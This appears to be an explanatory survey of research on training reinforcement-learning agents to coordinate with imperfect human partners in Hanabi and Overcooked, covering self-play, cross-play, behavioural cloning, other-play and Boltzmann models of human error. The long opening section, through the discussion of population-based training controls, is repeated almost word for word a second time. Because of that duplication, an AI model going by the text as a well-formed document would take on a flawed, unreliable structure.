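# Training AI agents to coordinate with suboptimal or inconsistent human partners

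## Why do agents that cooperate well with each other fail with people?

Human–AI coordination research studies how a computer program, called an agent, can share a task with a person, for instance in a simulated kitchen, in a cooperative card game or on the road. Researchers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Practice with people is slow and expensive, so the agent mostly practises with other programs, very often copies of itself. Pairs of agents trained this way can come close to a perfect score, but the score often drops sharply when a person replaces one of them.

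### Shared reward and hidden information

The usual mathematical description of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world has a state that changes step by step. Each player sees only part of that state and chooses an action on the basis of what it has seen and done so far, and all players receive the same reward. A player's policy is the rule that turns its history into probabilities for its next action. For two players with policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, the quantity to maximise is the expected total reward

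$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}\right],$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the shared reward after step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

In self-play, one training run trains both players together to find the pair of policies with the highest $J$. In cross-play, researchers test agents from separate training runs, often runs of the same method, by scoring them together. The best response to a partner with a fixed policy $\pi^2$ is the policy $\pi^1$ that scores highest with that partner. Successful self-play produces an agent that is a best response to its own copy, but it doesn't train the agent to respond well to anyone else.

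That gap matters little in chess, Go or poker, the games that made self-play well known. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) explains that two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss may have many equilibria (pairs of policies from which neither player gains by changing policy alone), but these are interchangeable. An agent that finds any one of them is guaranteed a minimum result against every opponent. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because a policy's value depends on what the teammate does.

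*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair of agents trained together settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point every time. Agents from different training runs have usually settled on different levers, so they score nothing when paired. Strangers who each pick a 1-point lever at random match one time in nine, for an expected 0.11 points, so the 0.9 lever is the sensible choice. Ordinary self-play gives agents no reason to pick it, because the other nine are worth more to a pair that trains together.

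Human error is a separate problem. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with two small game trees. In the competitive game, the agent takes a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a joint payoff of 8, but the human partner makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the worst result on the tree. An agent can therefore fail with a flawless partner who chose a different lever, or with a partner who shares all its habits but makes mistakes, and fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

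### Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from two games. Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which everyone holds their cards facing outwards, so that each player sees all hands except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player does one of three things:

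- give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight information tokens and points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card without necessarily knowing what it is.

A team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit its stack. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the third life is gone, or when the deck has run out and everyone has had one last turn. Each card on a stack earns a point, for a maximum of 25, but under the published rules a team that loses all three lives scores zero. In much of the research, teams keep their points even then, so a Hanabi score is hard to interpret without knowing which scoring rule applies.

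Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore rely on conventions, which are shared rules that let a hint convey more than it literally reveals. If two players have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, the partner learns from "green" that the card is green and that they should play it now. People base conventions on reasons, such as why a partner would mention a particular card, but training can produce almost any convention. In one agent that Bard and colleagues examined, colour hints meant that the partner could probably discard their fourth card. In another agent trained by the same method, the choice of colour indicated which card to play.

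Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with one self-play method, varying the neural network's design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies but 2.52 in cross-play, when paired with one another. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then each played one game with a strong self-play agent and one with an agent trained by other-play. Other-play is a variant of self-play that repeatedly shuffles the colour labels between partners so that no convention can depend on a particular colour. People averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the other-play agent. These averages include points from games in which the players lost all their lives, which the published rules would score as zero. That happened in 17 of the 20 games with the self-play agent and 9 of the 20 with the other-play agent.

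The self-play agent in that human test could cooperate in cross-play, scoring 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Such agents can evidently share habits that no person at the board game club had.

### Overcooked

The second game, which Carroll and colleagues built for their study, is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of them. The team delivers as many soups as it can in a game that usually lasts 400 steps.

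The five standard kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different job. In Coordination Ring, both cooks must travel around a loop, ideally in the same direction. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around, but this method is far from obvious.

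In Overcooked, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, unlike in Hanabi, where some cards are hidden, but neither cook knows what the other is about to do. Conventions in Overcooked are mostly about movement and the division of labour, such as who gives way, which pot to fill, and whether to go round the kitchen clockwise.

### Training against a model of people

Carroll and colleagues used this game to test whether an agent does better if it trains with a partner that resembles a person. They collected between 12 and 17 usable games per kitchen, each played by two workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They split each kitchen's games in half and trained a model on each half by behavioural cloning, which fits a network to predict the action a person took in a given situation. One model served as a training partner, and the other, called the human proxy, stood in for people at test time.

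The researchers made the first clone the agent's partner, treated the clone's actions as part of the environment, and trained the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting agent approximates a best response to the clone. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook well and relied on the clone to earn the points. So, in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, agents began training in pure self-play and gradually shifted to training with the clone.

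The comparison agents were trained by self-play or by population-based training, in which several agents (here only three) train with one another while mutated copies of the best replace the worst. When paired with the human proxy, both kinds scored far lower than they did with their own kind, and they struggled to match even the clone itself. The best response to the clone scored much higher.

Part of the drop occurs because the human proxy is a weaker partner than another self-play agent. To measure that part, the researchers trained a further agent directly with the proxy, the partner it would meet in the test. This pair scored lower than two self-play agents together, because the proxy's errors limit what any partner can achieve. But the ordinary self-play agents scored much lower still when paired with the proxy. The proxy's low skill cannot explain that second shortfall, which came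 from the agents' own play. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup there while the human filled the bottom one.

In the test with real people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The best response to the clone scored higher than the self-play and population-based training agents in three kitchens, and about level with the better of them in the other two. Across kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). In some kitchens, it also did significantly better with a person than two people did together.

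The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people figured out the self-play agents' rigid habits and worked around them, which the proxy could not do. They also note that the clone was a poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and that a best response to a poor model inherits the model's mistakes. This problem can be severe, as an experiment that replaced reinforcement learning with a planning algorithm showed. The planner did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but when it planned for one clone and was paired with the other, the two often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game.

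The data filtering matters more for the question of imperfect partners. Before cloning, the researchers discarded human games with very low scores, roughly those below what one person could have earned alone. After the human test, they removed 41 games that ended early, or in which the person did nothing or got in the agent's way without really attempting the task, perhaps to see what would break it. With those games put back, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06), while the advantage over population-based training remained. The best-known evidence for training with a human model is therefore strong for people who try and are reasonably competent, but weakest for the partners who differ most from an ideal teammate.

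*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 114 people, each of whom played with every type of agent. Training with a clone, which the paper calls behavioural cloning play, again beat self-play (p < 0.001).

It is less clear why training with a clone works. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent meets more varied situations, and that variety might help whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because population-based training also supplies variety and still failed. I would not rely on that argument, because the population had only three agents. A fairer control would need many more partners, and more varied ones.

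## Why do agents that cooperate well with each other fail with people?

Research on human–AI coordination studies how a computer program can share a task with a person, such as cooking in a simulated kitchen, playing a cooperative card game or driving in traffic. Researchers usually train such a program, called an agent, by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Because practice with people is slow and expensive, the agent mostly practises with other programs, very often copies of itself. Pairs of agents trained this way can come close to a perfect score, but the score often collapses when a person replaces one of them.

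### Shared reward and hidden information

The usual mathematical description of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world has a state that changes step by step. Each player sees only part of that state and chooses an action on the basis of what it has seen and done so far, and all players receive the same reward. A player's policy is the rule that turns its history into probabilities for its next action. For two players with policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, the quantity to maximise is the expected total reward

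$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}\right],$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the shared reward after step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

In self-play, one training run trains both players' policies to find the pair with the highest $J$. The best response to a fixed partner policy $\pi^2$ is the policy $\pi^1$ that gets the highest $J$ with it. Successful self-play produces an agent that is a best response to its own copy, but nothing in the procedure makes it a good response to any other partner. In cross-play, researchers test agents from separate training runs, often of the same method, by scoring them together.

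That gap matters little in chess, Go or poker, the games that made self-play well known. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss may have many equilibria (pairs of policies from which neither player gains by deviating), but these are interchangeable. An agent that finds any one of them has a guaranteed minimum result against every opponent. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because a policy's value depends on what the teammate does.

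Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a ten-lever game. Two players each pull a lever and score its points only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point every time. Two agents from different training runs have usually settled on different levers, so they score nothing. Strangers who pick a 1-point lever at random match one time in nine, for an expected 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is therefore the better choice for strangers, but ordinary self-play favors the other nine because a pair trained together scores more with them.

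Human error is a separate problem. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with two small game trees. In the competitive tree, the agent takes a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent aims for a joint payoff of 8, but the human partner makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the worst result on the tree. An agent can therefore fail with a partner who shares all its habits but makes mistakes, as well as with a flawless partner who chose a different lever, and fixing one of these problems need not fix the other.

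### Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from two games. Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which everyone holds their cards facing outwards, so that each player sees all hands except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player does one of three things:

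- give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight information tokens and points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, with or without knowing what it is.

The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit its stack. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the third life is gone, or when the deck has run out and everyone has had one last turn. Each card on a stack earns a point, for a maximum of 25, but under the published rules a team that loses all three lives scores zero. In much of the early research, the team keeps its points instead, so a Hanabi score is hard to interpret without knowing which scoring rule was used.

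Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Players on good teams therefore infer more from a hint than it literally reveals. If two players share a convention of naming a card's colour only when the card is playable, a partner who hears "green" learns that the card is green and can be played now. People's conventions tend to have some reason behind them, such as the assumption that a partner mentions a card because it matters, whereas training can produce almost any convention. In the same study, one agent used colour hints to signal that its partner could probably discard their fourth card, while another agent trained by the same method used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play.

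Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents to play Hanabi with one self-play method, varying the neural network's design and the random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance events. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies but 2.52 in cross-play, when paired with one another. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then each played one game with a strong self-play agent and one with an agent trained by other-play, a variant of self-play that keeps shuffling the colour labels between partners to discourage conventions about particular colours. People averaged 9.15 points with the self-play agent and 15.75 with the other-play agent. These averages include points from games in which the players lost all their lives, which the published rules would score as zero. That happened in 17 of the 20 games with the self-play agent and 9 of the 20 with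 the other-play agent.

That self-play agent could coordinate in cross-play, where it scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Agents trained the same way can evidently share habits that do not suit people.

### Overcooked

For the second game, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of them. In the study's tests, the team had 400 steps to deliver as many soups as it could.

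The five kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different job. Coordination Ring is a loop that both cooks must travel without blocking each other. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around, but this strategy is far from obvious.

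Unlike in Hanabi, where some cards are hidden, both cooks can see the whole kitchen, but neither knows what the other is about to do. Conventions here mostly concern movement and the division of labour, such as who gives way, which pot to fill, and whether to go round clockwise.

### Training against a model of people

Carroll and colleagues used this game to test whether an agent does better if it trains with a partner that resembles a person. They collected between 12 and 17 usable games per kitchen, each played by two workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They split each set in half and trained a model on each half by behavioural cloning, which fits a network to predict the action a person took in a given situation. One model served as the agent's training partner, and the other, called the human proxy, stood in for people at test time.

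The researchers made the first clone the agent's partner, treated the clone's actions as part of the environment, and trained the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning. This produced an approximate best response to the clone. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook well and left the clone to earn the points. So in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the researchers began with pure self-play and gradually shifted to training with the clone.

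The comparison agents came from self-play and population-based training. In population-based training, several agents (here only three) train with one another, and copies of the best agents, with altered training settings, replace the worst. Both kinds of agent scored far lower with the human proxy than with agents of their own kind, and they struggled to match even the clone itself. The best response to the clone did much better.

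Part of the drop occurs because the human proxy is a weaker partner. To measure that part, the researchers trained another agent directly with the same proxy used in the test. This pair scored lower than two self-play agents together, because the proxy's errors limit what any partner can achieve. But the ordinary self-play agents scored well below even this level when paired with the proxy. The proxy's low skill cannot explain that second gap, which came from the agents' rigidity. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup there while the human filled the bottom one.

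In the test with real people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The best response to the clone scored higher than the self-play and population-based training agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across kitchens, its advantage over each was statistically significant (p = .01 and p < .01, respectively). In some cases it also did significantly better with a person than two people did together.

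The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agents' fixed habits and adapted to them, which the proxy could not do. They also note that the clone modeled people poorly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the agent had wrong expectations there. A wrong model had severe effects in an experiment that used a planning algorithm instead of reinforcement learning. The planner did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but when it planned for one clone and played with the other, the pair often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game.

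The filtering of the data matters more for the question of imperfect partners. Before cloning, the researchers discarded human games with very low scores, roughly those below what one person could have earned alone. After the human test, they removed 41 games that ended early or in which the person did nothing, or made no real attempt at the task and got in the agent's way, perhaps to see what would break it. When those games were included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06), while the advantage over population-based training remained. So the evidence is reasonably firm for fairly competent people who try, and weakest for the partners who differ most from an ideal teammate.

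*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 114 people, each of whom played with every type of agent. Training with a clone, which the paper calls behavioural cloning play, again beat self-play (p < 0.001).

It is less clear why training with a clone works. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent meets more varied situations, which might help whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because population-based training should also make an agent robust, yet it still failed. That argument is weak because the population had only three agents. A fairer control would need many more partners, with greater differences between them.

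### Names for the problem of an unfamiliar partner

Researchers describe the meeting with a new partner in three ways, and the differences affect what a score can prove.

Ad hoc teamwork is the oldest and broadest term. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) defined the concept in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* and challenged the field to build agents that could work with many types of teammate without coordinating beforehand. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) keeps essentially the same definition. The teammate may be a person or a program of any origin, and the agent typically learns about the teammate while they work.

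Zero-shot coordination, in Hu and colleagues' strict sense, is narrower. The problem is to find a training method that several designers should agree on when they build agents separately, knowing that the agents will meet once and have no time to learn about each other. The designers may share the method but not its results. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) formalises a version in which they also cannot agree on names for the actions and observations. The partner is always trained by the same method, so cross-play measures success directly.

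Playing with people is ad hoc teamwork, because people are not produced by the same method as the agent. Many authors call it zero-shot coordination, and Strouse and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. This loose usage is a problem only when someone takes a high cross-play score as proof that an agent suits people. The score can't prove that, because the same Hanabi agent scored 20.99 points in one test and 9.15 in the other.

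Few-shot coordination allows a small number of joint games before the score counts. The term's use in Hanabi comes from *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei and colleagues, 2023). *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) summarizes that paper as finding that current zero-shot methods struggle to adapt to new partners. Bard and colleagues had proposed a similar test for Hanabi, in which the agent first observes ten games that its future teammates play among themselves and then joins them for one.

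### Restrict first, then loosen

In all these settings, the agent has to act before it knows much about its partner. One answer is to start with a constrained policy, restricted so that many partners can tolerate it, and relax the restriction as the agent learns more about its partner. Two restrictions are most common in the research.

One approach forbids the agent to assume any conventions. In the card game Hanabi, such a grounded policy takes the hint "green" to mean only that a card is green. Off-belief learning, introduced by Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) in *Off-Belief Learning*, trains agents to play as well as possible under that rule. The drawback is that literal hints cannot convey everything the players need to know.

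The other restriction keeps the agent close to human play. Training starts from a human-like policy, called the anchor policy, and penalises the agent for departing from it. The anchor is often a behavioural clone, but it has a different role from the clone in the Overcooked experiment. That clone was the agent's partner, so the agent could play strangely as long as the pair scored well. An anchor constrains the agent's own moves, which keeps its play recognisable to people but risks preserving some of people's bad habits.

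An agent can move beyond its starting restriction by reasoning more deeply, learning from human data, or adapting during play. With deeper reasoning, a grounded agent assumes that its partner also plays sensibly and draws conclusions from the partner's choices. For example, if the partner could have played a card but did not, the agent infers that the partner probably knows something about it. The agent has assumed sensible play rather than observed it, so the inference fails if the partner simply overlooked the card. Human data show which conventions the people in the dataset use, but not which ones the current partner follows. Adaptation during play uses evidence about the current partner, but that evidence accumulates slowly, and some of it becomes outdated if the partner starts playing differently.

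The main rival approach does not restrict the policy and relies on the choice of training partners, including deliberately bad ones. Carroll and colleagues had already suggested a version of this in 2019, in which the training population contains many models of people. These models need not be individually accurate as long as together they cover the range of human behaviour.

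## In what ways are human partners suboptimal or inconsistent?

People depart from ideal play in at least five ways. They make accidental mistakes, repeat the same mistakes, lack skill, follow conventions the agent does not know, and change how they play. An agent that expects ideal play fails in a different way in each case.

### Five departures from ideal play

A random slip is a one-off error that has no bearing on what the person does next. An Overcooked player might press the wrong key and step into the other cook's path, or a Hanabi player might mean to play their second card and pick up the third. The Overcooked slip usually does little harm because both cooks can see where the other is standing, although an agent trained by self-play may have little practice in the resulting position. The Hanabi slip can do more damage because an agent that models its partner as an ideal player treats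 the third card as a deliberate choice, and may draw false conclusions about what the partner knows.

Systematic bias makes people repeat the same error. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show this in three Overcooked kitchens, where real players return to the same situation several times within a single game and keep taking the same poor action. An agent that plans for the good action loses time at every repetition. *Human irrationality* (2021) lists biases that researchers can simulate, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. A short-sighted cook might keep filling the nearest pot while a finished soup sits at the other end of the kitchen.

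A low-skilled player doesn't know the better strategy or can't carry it out. In the Overcooked layout Counter Circuit, a novice may carry every onion around the kitchen because they haven't thought of passing onions across the counter, while an agent that expects the pass waits on the other side. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that teams of a person and an agent generally scored lower in Overcooked than teams of two agents, and attributes this to differences in participants' experience with the game. That is plausible, but scores alone can't distinguish inexperience from bias or unfamiliar habits.

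Unfamiliar conventions cause coordination failures even when both players are competent. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) describes a Hanabi convention of discarding unidentified cards from oldest to newest. An agent that relies on this may not protect its partner's valuable new card, and a partner who discards in a different order may then throw it away.

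Conventions can also make good play look like error. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) analysed 425 public Hanabi games, nearly all between two people. Before each play, they calculated every card's chance of failing, using only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The card that looked safest would have failed 15.6% of the time, but the card that people played failed only 5.3% of the time. An agent that assumed the safest-looking card was always the best play would have counted many of the better choices as mistakes.

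People's error rates also depended on which agent gave the hints, so some of what looks like human error comes from the pairing of person and agent. The same study examined older games that paired people with one of three agents, drawn at random for each game. The cards people played had a 38% to 41% literal chance of failing, whichever agent they played with. But people's actual failure rate was 14.4% with one of the two agents that choose hints by reasoning about intent, and 34.4% with Outer, which does not. The contrast with Outer persisted when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same participants' games with different agents.

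Players who score higher can still make less use of conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compared the human games with agents from five levels of off-belief learning, in which higher levels may infer more from a partner's choices. The highest-level agent averaged 24.16 points and the people 18.52, yet the people beat the literal odds by a wider margin (26.2 percentage points against 21.7). Much of their advantage came from hints that point at one card to convey something about another, which none of the agents had learned to use. The people came from a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so casual players may well play differently.

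People also change as they play. In experiments with the software framework *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from one Overcooked game to the next as they worked out shared strategies. People paired with an agent gradually made a larger share of the deliveries, although the team's performance did not change. An agent that predicts its partner will keep filling the pots may continue fetching dishes after the partner has started fetching them too.

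An agent usually can't tell from one odd move why its partner made it. A cook who goes anticlockwise round Coordination Ring may have made a mistake, may always go that way, or may have just decided to switch direction. The agent should ignore a mistake but plan around a habit, so it needs a model of its partner that can tell them apart over several moves.

### Boltzmann rationality

The most common model of imperfect choice, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more likely without making them certain. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the total future reward that the person can expect after taking it. The probability of the action is then

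$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))},$$

where the sum runs over all available actions and $\beta \ge 0$ is the rationality constant. When $\beta$ is 0, every action is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the person always takes the best action.

Suppose that a soup is ready, and that the cook can fetch a dish, worth 2, or another onion, worth 1. With two actions, the formula depends only on the difference in value:

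$$P(\text{dish})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2-1)}}.$$

The cook fetches the dish 73% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 99.3% of the time at $\beta=5$. If the dish were worth 4, even the cook with $\beta=1$ would fetch it 95% of the time, so the model predicts that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward.

That is reasonable for errors of judgement, but less so for hitting the wrong key. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an alternative for people who compare an AI system's outputs, in which the person follows the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. This allows for an occasional slip, however bad the resulting choice.

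The Boltzmann rule also has theoretical support. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that one can derive it as the most random distribution that fits certain features of observed behaviour, or as the behaviour of someone who must spend energy to find out which option is best. Neither derivation shows that people's errors are independent of one another.

### Why independent noise cannot represent a habit

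Suppose the cook fetches an onion, the worse of two actions, ten times in a row when a soup is ready. If each choice is an independent draw, the probability of that run is about $2\times10^{-22}$ with $\beta=5$, about two in a million with $\beta=1$, and 1 in 1,024 with $\beta=0$. The last figure is the maximum, because no permitted value of $\beta$ gives the worse action a probability above one half. The best-fitting model therefore has $\beta=0$ and predicts the eleventh choice at 50%, although the cook has made the same choice every time. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) makes the same point about the biased people it simulates, who are not Boltzmann-rational for any $\beta$ above 0.

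If $\beta$ is fixed in advance, a Boltzmann-rational model of a person does not change its predictions when the person repeats a choice. Laidlaw and Dragan use a version of Boltzmann rationality in which the probability of a trajectory, a whole sequence of states and actions, is proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its total reward. They show that the next action under this model depends only on the current state, not on earlier actions. In their example, a commuter can take route A, B or C. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. The model still predicts route B for the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first.

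An observer who did not know the commuter's goal could also misjudge what the commuter prefers. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) warns that someone who repeatedly fails to choose a preferred option because of a bias may appear not to prefer it. In Overcooked the agent knows the goal, so it can avoid this mistake, but it still has to predict its partner's habit.

### The Boltzmann policy distribution

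Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the exponential rule to whole policies. A policy covers every situation the person might meet, so a habit in one situation persists the next time it occurs. The Boltzmann policy distribution, or BPD, gives a policy $\pi$ the probability

$$p(\pi)\propto\exp(\beta J(\pi)),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward. Policies that earn more are more likely, but a mostly good policy with one bad habit keeps some probability. The agent starts with this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of policies that fit the partner's actions and lowers that of the others.

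A toy example with two policies shows how quickly an agent can learn a partner's habit. When a soup is finished, a cook with the good habit fetches a dish 90% of the time and an onion 10% of the time. A cook with the bad habit does the reverse. If the agent initially gives the good habit a probability of 90%, it expects an onion with probability $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9$, or 18%. After the cook fetches one onion, the two habits are equally likely and the prediction rises to 50%. A second onion raises it to 82% and a third to 89%, close to the 90% the agent would predict if it were certain of the bad habit.

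A real kitchen has far too many policies to list, so the researchers train a neural network that takes the current state and 1,000 random numbers and produces action probabilities. Each set of numbers gives a different policy. They train the network to produce varied policies that score well. They then sample 50,000 policies, simulate a game with each, and train a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones. The training requires a simulator and a known reward, but no human data.

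The code documentation, PyPI's *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, explains that $1/\beta$ controls how suboptimal the simulated person is and $\alpha$ controls how inconsistent they are. The Overcooked experiments set these to 0.1 and 0.2. A person with a high $\alpha$ varies their actions in the same situation, but the probabilities behind those actions stay fixed throughout the game, so the setting can't represent someone who learns or changes strategy.

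The method also involves some self-play. When the researchers computed the distribution for Overcooked, both cooks used the same policy, so a habit counted as good if two cooks who shared it scored well together. A cook who leaves every delivery to a faster partner would get very little probability, because two such cooks would score no points.

### How well the policy distribution predicted and collaborated

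Laidlaw and Dragan first simulated people who walk round an obstacle to pick apples. The most consistent always took their usual direction, while the least consistent chose at random on each trip. The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) predicted the consistent walkers especially well. It also predicted the random walkers better than Boltzmann rationality did, even though they had no usual direction, because Boltzmann rationality allowed for them turning back halfway, which they never did.

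To test predictions of real behaviour, the researchers used games between people that Carroll and colleagues had collected in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Each game lasted around 1,200 steps, or about three minutes. The researchers scored each model by cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the action the person takes. Chance is $\ln 6$, or about 1.79, the cross-entropy of a model that rates Overcooked's six actions as equally likely. Boltzmann rationality and a self-play policy predicted no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The BPD did nearly as well as a behavioural clone trained on a separate set of human games in the same kitchens.

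Most of the recorded actions were "stay", in which the cook does nothing. A control model that started from random policies and had no information about the reward initially seemed to predict about as well as the BPD and the clone, largely because it kept predicting "stay". When the "stay" actions were excluded, the control predicted poorly, and Boltzmann rationality did better than before but still worse than the BPD and the clone. The BPD's cross-entropy remained similar to the clone's, but the BPD predicted the correct action slightly less often. The finding that Boltzmann rationality is no better than chance therefore depends partly on how often people stand still, but it ranks behind the BPD and the clone either way.

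The researchers then trained agents as best responses to each partner model and paired them with a human proxy. They ran 1,000 games of 400 steps for each arrangement of starting positions. Agents trained with the BPD outscored those trained with Boltzmann rationality in all three kitchens. They sometimes fell short of the best response to the behavioural clone, and Laidlaw and Dragan name Forced Coordination as one such case. The lower accuracy on actions other than "stay" may explain this. Coming close is still a good result for an approach that needs no human games for training.

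An agent that could use its partner's past actions scored about the same as one that saw only the current state, although in theory it should have been able to adapt to the partner's habits. The gain over Boltzmann rationality therefore did not depend on learning about the partner during play, and more likely came from training with a wide range of plausible partners. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are harder to train. The test partner may also have hidden a benefit of memory, because a clone trained on many people's games blends their habits and has less of a personal routine to learn. Testing with real people could have settled this, but the study used only the clone.

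### Rationality that varies by state

A person may be reliable in one part of a task and careless in another. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) replaces the constant $\beta$ with a function $\beta(s)$, so that the weight on reward can differ between, for example, an open kitchen and a crowded corridor. This small change keeps the mathematics manageable, but someone who makes little effort to avoid a situation could now be either error-prone there or indifferent to being there. To address this, Lerner fits the model to several people at once and assumes that they share a goal but differ in where they err.

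The evidence for this method is thin. It seemed to recover the right settings from simulated agents in a small grid, but Lerner did not run the planned experiments on human data from Overcooked. The method also assumes that a person's games are independent, which Lerner notes is false if people improve between games. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a related idea to human feedback, letting $\beta$ vary with context so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less.

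### What the models leave out

Boltzmann rationality and the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) both assume that the person is probably close to optimal, so Laidlaw and Dragan warn that neither may work for someone who plays very badly. The BPD also assumes that the person sees the whole state. It doesn't model a Hanabi player who misreads a hint, nor does it model hidden preferences or limited perception, which other researchers build directly into training partners.

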